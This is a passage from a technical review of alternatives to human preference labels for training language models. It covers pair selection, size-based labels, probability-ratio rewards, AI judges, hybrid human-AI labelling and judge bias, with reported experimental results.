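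The count of 5,000 to 10,000 labels leaves out those used to build the selector. Melikidze and colleagues started from a finished reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that every model in the series was trained on 26 million curated pairs. A developer in a specialised field with no good reward model might save far fewer labels. One rule in the comparison, the model-size rule of Geng and colleagues, needed no labels. Applied to models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, it raised the average by 13.7 points with DPO, slightly more than any rule that used the judge. But its pairs were much worse than random ones for training a reward model.

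### When random pairs are good enough

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting pairs in online DPO. Their method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest gaps in DPO score. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs from the same policy, in tests with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including three versions of GPT-5. Each round of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took about 20 times as long.

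Their explanation is that a modern pretrained model needs little steering, and that random pairs of its current answers are already varied and relevant. If so, DeepMind's tenfold reduction in labels may come more from updating the policy online than from choosing which pairs to label. The experiments differ too much to settle this. Oh and colleagues tested one selection method and trained without a separate reward model, which Asghari and colleagues also tried and found uncompetitive.

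Selecting pairs did help when training was unstable. With one judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on random harmlessness pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks because some runs collapsed. It lost no points when trained on selected pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two models on the same three subsets of preference data and concluded that different models need different pairs.

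### A test with human labels

The best evidence that selection can save human labels comes from Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They argue that a learner shouldn't ask about the pair whose scores it knows least precisely, as many methods do, but about the pair whose winner is most in doubt. Suppose the learner estimates that answer A scores 5 more than answer B, give or take 3. The estimate is imprecise, but A almost certainly wins. If the estimate is 0.1, give or take 1, the winner is unknown. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

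$$D-|\hat d|$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated difference in score and $D$ is the margin of error. The value is −2 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second.

The number of labels this saves depends on how many pairs are close. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true score difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1. The number of labels needed to find a pair's winner is proportional to one over the square of the difference, so the close pair needs 100 times as many as each of the others. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a method that spreads its labels almost evenly needs about 10,000 in total, because it has to give every pair as many as the close one needs. The new rule stops collecting labels for the easy pairs sooner and needs about 200.

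Zhao and Jun tested the rule on HH, where people had made the choices. They hid the labels and revealed them in batches of 50 as each method selected them. Over 50 runs, training on the labels their rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than training on labels selected at random or by four other methods. It also did better at picking the best of eight new answers, as judged by two reward models, although some of those differences were within the margin of error.

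The learner in this test fitted only one weight to each number in a fixed 2-billion-parameter model's representation of the text, so it would stop improving with more labels sooner than a fully trained reward model. The theory also treats every wrongly predicted pair as equally bad. But a policy does little harm by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers, and a developer may not want to spend half the budget finding out which is better.

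## Replacing human labels with free heuristics and AI judges

Careful selection reduces the number of human labels a developer has to buy, but a developer can also avoid them entirely by getting every label from a rule or a language model. Geng and colleagues used one of the cheapest rules, which is to label the larger model's answer as better without reading it.

### Labels from the size of the model

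Geng and colleagues tested the rule against the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To build that dataset, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, had answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o had scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but they took new answers from pairs of small Qwen 2.5 models and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one.

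| Preference data used for DPO | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Strong models' answers, GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, GPT-4o labels | 62.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B, labelled by size | 59.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the SFT model. The policy therefore scored well above both models whose answers it had learned from. With another starting model, OLMo 2, the size rule also matched the developer's preference data (55.0 against 54.8).

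The third and fourth rows differ only in the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and the average score was nearly the same with either set of labels. The results differed noticeably only on AlpacaEval 2, where the averages suggest that the size rule did better. AlpacaEval 2 is also the only one of the eleven benchmarks in which a judge compares two answers. The others test things like mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o's labels added little to the policy's measured abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would like the policy's answers.

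Redundancy probably explains part of the result. If GPT-4o's labels were all correct, the size rule would mislabel 19.5% of pairs. By the formula for random flips, 271,000 labels with that error rate are worth about 100,000 correct ones, which is still plenty. The rule's errors aren't random, but many are probably on pairs where the two answers are about equally good.

The direction of the labels did matter. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2 instead. The midpoint of the two results is close to the starting score, so the training procedure itself probably contributed little.

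The rule also has limits. Across 21 datasets built from different pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap between the answers, up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse than the SFT model. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

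To explain how two weak models can teach a stronger one, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. Let $\alpha_0$ be how closely the student's boundary lines up with the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the same for the better and worse teacher. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

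which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both are worse than the student. The teachers' errors add a second term, but with many dimensions those errors rarely point the same way as the student's, so they seldom make its mistakes worse. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the useful signal is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and 0.020 for one at 0.95. The same pairs therefore teach a strong student less.

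### How a pair can carry its own label

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive a result that shows where the signal in such pairs comes from. Suppose the chosen answers to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that the data record $a$ beating $b$ rather than the reverse are

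$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

DPO fits these odds, so the score of each answer becomes $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, and the policy converges to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\pi_w$ is a 3-billion-parameter model and $\pi_l$ a 1.5-billion-parameter one, DPO makes the policy more likely to write whatever the larger model writes more often than the smaller one. The whole signal comes from the developer's choice of which model writes the preferred answers and which writes the rejected ones, so nobody has to judge individual answers.

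The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how much information that decision provides. Knowing which model wrote each answer gives $1-h(0.805)=0.29$ bits about GPT-4o's choice. The other 0.71 bits of each GPT-4o label, some of which are surely noise, did not raise the benchmark average. The size rule may have produced poor training data for reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* because a reward model trained on such pairs can succeed by recognising the larger model's writing, which won't help it compare two answers from the same model.

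The ratio can also serve as a score for answers from any source. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) label pairs with

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{strong}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{weak}}(y\mid x)}$$

where both models come from the same family. Each model only has to compute the probability of an existing answer. DPO's own score is a special case, with the trained policy on top and its reference model underneath.

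Xu, Xu and colleagues tested the ratio with 221 pairs of Llama and Mistral models on RewardBench, whose response pairs people have checked. The ratio was more accurate when the two models' Arena-Hard scores were further apart, and close to chance when the models were about equally good. A base model usually worked better in the denominator than the reference model that DPO theory recommends. With instructions suited to the type of prompt, one pair of 7-billion-parameter models reached 82.6% accuracy. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from the ratio raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 40.7%.

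This method is free only because someone else has already paid for the preference training it relies on. Xu, Xu and colleagues advise using a strong model that aligns well with human preferences and a weak one with no preference training. Two such models differ mainly in that training, so the ratio recovers what the strong model learned from it.

More generally, the ratio reflects any difference between two models, including differences unrelated to quality. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it to compare Llama 3 models with Gemma 2 models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" With Llama in the numerator, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations, and swapping the two models would reverse that order.

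### Better answers or a bigger gap

Pan and colleagues also ran experiments, and the results seem to contradict the idea that the gap between two weak answers is enough. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model, which scored 12.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and used a reward model to sort the answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest level to the best raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best answer, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer they rejected.

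Improving the chosen answers also widens the gap, so they tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen answers were held constant.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they emphasise different tests. In the experiment where the rejected answer was always the worst one, choosing the best answers rather than those at the second-lowest level added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, but only 1.1 on school mathematics and 3.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Geng and colleagues plot an average over eleven benchmarks, only one of which is AlpacaEval. They also find that the quality of the chosen answers matters until it reaches the policy's own level. Good chosen answers may therefore mostly improve how the policy writes, which AlpacaEval rewards,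 while a clear gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers may be enough to improve its results on problems with known solutions.

Pan and colleagues' claim that it is unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than its chosen answers seems too strong. When the SFT model trained on answers from a Llama model that scores 75.7% on school mathematics, its own score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%. Part of their theory implies that an answer missing from the data keeps its old probability. That would be true if the policy stored a separate number for every answer, but a neural network generalises, so training on some answers changes the probability of others. In an extreme case, a model learned to prefer three headings to two and then wrote 81 headings.

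Pan and colleagues also trained the SFT model on the best answers alone. It scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval, against 37.6% for a version of DPO that also used fresh rejected answers from the policy, so imitating the best answers achieved 93% of the gain. But this method still relied on comparisons, because the reward model had compared the answers before training to pick the best ones.

In *LIMA* (Meta, 2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a large model on 1,000 carefully chosen example answers and no preference labels, and argued that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. Later that year, Lin and colleagues put a few example answers in a base model's prompt, without further training. In later tests, this worked surprisingly well but usually not as well as fine-tuning. Both methods avoid preference labels but still depend on people who can recognise or write a good answer.

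### What the starting model already prefers

A reward model inherits some of its preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to 54 versions of the "greatest thing ever" question and its opposite. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

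Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two shrank only during the first third of training. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third model family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other researchers still showed the difference after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original model.

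One-word answers are an unusual test, and few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love. The result is informative for that reason, because the reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining where the pairs offer no evidence. Human labels may therefore have little effect on a policy's values, even if they greatly affect its style.

A reward model's score also depends on the model it starts from, even when the labels are the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a combined set of about 350,000 preference pairs. The best one scored 64.9% when training started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 72.8% when it started from the Instruct version. The extra 8 points came from Meta's earlier training of the Instruct version to follow instructions.

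Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model. They compared the scores that different reward models gave to eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tülu, regardless of which preference data the reward models were trained on.

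Some researchers skip the labels and read a reward directly from a model's probabilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. The proof assumes that the training text is close to what an expert would write, which is doubtful for text from the internet. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses a simple version, the average log-probability per token:

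$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$.

However, when a model trains on its own probabilities and the reward is the total log-probability under the reference model, the policy keeps the reference model's ranking of answers and just chooses the likeliest ones more often. This training therefore can't correct a mistake the model makes with high confidence. Using a larger model's probabilities to train a smaller one avoids this limit, because the larger model can rank the answers differently.

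In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B improved more when an external reward model trained on preference data chose its training pairs than when it chose them itself by either of two standard methods. A third method, which trained the model's two internal rewards to agree, improved the model more than the external reward model did.

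### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge reads both answers, so it can detect differences that a size rule can't. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, the 2022 method in which Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with the choices of a model that followed a written list of principles. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* then compared the two kinds of label directly. People liked summaries from the policy trained on AI labels about as much as those from the policy trained on human labels. Few later studies have asked people to judge the final answers.

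Later work mostly combines the two sources. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with GPT-4o's labels and ask people only about those that look doubtful:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both answers in each pair.
3. If the chosen answer scores much higher, the method trusts the label. If it scores much lower, the method reverses the label automatically. People label some of the pairs in which it scores only a little lower.
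4. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and the human ones, each repeated four times, and the process starts again.

After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. People had labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's HH and 7% in a collection of Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies with their SFT models on 4,000 prompts per dataset:

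| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after a model had flipped some | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues call the last row human. Before the experiment, they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in the summaries. They also used these corrected labels in place of annotators' answers in the second and third rows. Even when only 6% of the pairs were labeled this way, the labels therefore drew on all 161,000 original HH labels and were less noisy than real annotators' answers would have been.

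The correction also made the labels easier to learn. The final reward model matched 91.8% of the corrected HH labels, whereas reward models in earlier sections matched only about 70% of the original labels. The 6–7% figure is therefore a best case.

The comparison looks quite different with the original human labels. On summaries, GPT-4o's labels recovered 98% of the gain from the human ones. On HH, neither set of labels improved the policy much, and each result is within about one standard error of 50%. This may be partly because the HH SFT model had already trained on the answers people chose, so even the policy given only GPT-4o's labels during DPO had learned something from the human labels.

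Targeted human labels weren't enough by themselves. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the reward model's accuracy on HH reached 87.7% after five rounds. It reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out uncertain pairs. A few thousand good labels can evidently have little effect when mixed with a much larger number of mediocre ones, unless the training gives them extra weight.

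### Which prompts people help with most

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, had both crowdworkers and GPT-4 label the same 10,000 pairs. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and scored each model on RewardBench. They then fit a regression to predict the score from which kinds of pairs had human labels, and used it to search for the best mixture. Reward models trained on the selected mixtures did 7–13% better than those trained on either source alone. The advantage was 2–3% when they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers.

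In a summary of the work, Miranda (2024) reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels beat one with 100% on these pairs. Fitting the regression required both kinds of label on the whole collection, so this result doesn't show that a developer needs only 37% as many human labels. The search also optimized directly for RewardBench score, which may be why the advantage was much smaller on other tests. But the regression also found good mixtures for other datasets.

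Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that GPT-4 handles simple requests well enough, and that the most complex ones are at least as hard for people as for GPT-4. If so, the human advantage should shift towards harder prompts as AI judges improve, and disappear on prompts that annotators can't judge reliably.

### A tiny judge trained on some of the labels

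An AI judge doesn't have to be large. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained judges with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The judges labelled the other 70%, and much larger policies trained on the result. Each pair counted in proportion to the judge's confidence,

$$C=2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

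where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the answer it prefers. A pair at 55% gets a weight of 0.1 and one at 95% gets 0.9.

These policies did better than policies trained on all the human labels in seven of eight settings, even though the judges matched only 63–69% of people's choices on the HH data. This is probably partly because a small model learns only the broad patterns in the labels, so its own choices leave out much of the raters' noise.

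Weighting the labels seems to have mattered more than whether they came from humans or a judge. Afzali and colleagues compared three ways of running DPO on the same 70% of the pairs. Averaged over three datasets, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 73.7% with human labels, 74.8% with a judge's unweighted labels and 75.6% with the judge's weighted labels. For a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy, the figures were 58.4%, 57.9% and 60.3%. They didn't weight the human labels, although a judge trained on the first 30% could have supplied weights for those too.

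The scores also have weaknesses. Each comes from a single run and measures how often a reward model scores the policy's answer above the SFT model's. Some SFT models were trained on the answers people chose and others on the answers the judge chose, so a policy can get a higher score just because it was compared with a weaker SFT model. The benefit of the weighted labels also seems to shrink as policies grow. On HH, they beat the human labels by 9.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy but by only 1.8 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

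| Study | Share of labels from people | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | None | Benchmarks, mostly with known answers |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | 6–7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Afzali and colleagues | 20–30% | A reward model |
| Miranda and colleagues | About 37% | RewardBench and other benchmarks |

People did not compare the final answers in any of these four tests, so the AI labels may look better than they are if the evaluators favour the same kinds of answers as the labellers.

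### How closely judges match people

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites one study in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In another study it cites, AI judges of harmfulness did little better than chance on answers produced by deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. Both findings can be true, because a judge may do well on ordinary chat and badly on unusual text.

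The *PRIMEAPE* benchmark (November 2026) compares twelve AI judges with human labels in seven languages and on five criteria. A rule that always gives the most common label, often a tie, matched the human labels 66% of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. The judges called far fewer ties than people did, especially on safety and truthfulness. Missing ties matters less for preference training, which usually discards them. When each kind of label counts equally, nine of the twelve judges beat the rule.

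The judges' ranking depended heavily on the prompt, which is more worrying for preference training. *PRIMEAPE* used three prompts, and the same judge came first with all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. The benchmark measures agreement and doesn't train policies, so it can't show how much these differences would matter after training.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls an AI judge biased if its probability of preferring an answer differs from people's. Buying more AI labels doesn't remove such a bias, but a developer can estimate it by having people label some of the same pairs. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with lists. The judge labels a very large number of pairs and people label $n$ of them. If the judge agrees with people at a rate of $a$, and both choose each side about half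 the time, the best unbiased combination of the two has a variance of about

$$\frac{1-(2a-1)^2}{4n}$$

compared with $1/(4n)$ from the human labels alone. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. At that rate, unlimited AI labels save only 9% of the human ones. At 80% agreement they save 36%, and at 90% they save 64%.

These savings are small compared with those in the training experiments, because here the estimate of what people prefer must contain no bias from the judge. A developer who only wants a better policy can accept some bias, particularly if the judge's labels are less noisy than people's.

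### The human judgement inside the judge

The main objection to all these results is that the substitutes already contain human judgement, often including the preference labels used to train the models that now act as judges. When GPT-4o's labels work as well as new human ones, this may be because earlier human labels taught GPT-4o what people like.

Several of these methods clearly draw on earlier training in what people prefer. The tiny judges were trained directly on 20–30% of the labels they later replaced. The probability ratio works best when one of its two models has had preference training. Even the size rule relies on Instruct models, which developers had already trained to give the kind of answer people want. Some developers also still collect human judgements specifically to train judges. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026)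 uses preference labels with a person's one- or two-sentence explanation of the choice.

A developer deciding whether to buy 100,000 labels can reasonably ignore this history. If an AI judge produces an equally good policy, the new labels aren't worth their price, whatever the judge learned from. But we can't infer much from the same result about what would happen if nobody had ever collected preference labels, because the recovered fraction measures the loss from leaving out one dataset while keeping every earlier one.

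The difference also matters in practice when the earlier labels don't cover what a developer needs. A judge may have very little information about the preferences of lawyers in a particular firm or people using a new kind of product. Tastes also change, as they seem to have done with jokes. In these cases, a judge can be consistent and agree with other judges but still mispredict what people want.

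To measure the value of human preference labels as a whole, researchers would need a judge that had never benefited from them, even indirectly. Base models aren't trained on preference labels, but recent ones have probably read a lot of text written by chat models that were. An older base model would avoid most of that text, but it would also be a weaker judge, so a poor result could reflect either its lack of preference labels or its lack of ability.

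Many experiments also never compare AI labels with human ones. Geng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's labels with the size rule, and Pan and colleagues used a reward model to determine which answers were good. Their results show that one automatic signal can replace another. They would be evidence about human labels only if the choices of GPT-4o or the reward model matched people's, and with an agreement rate of around 65%, people could often prefer a different answer.
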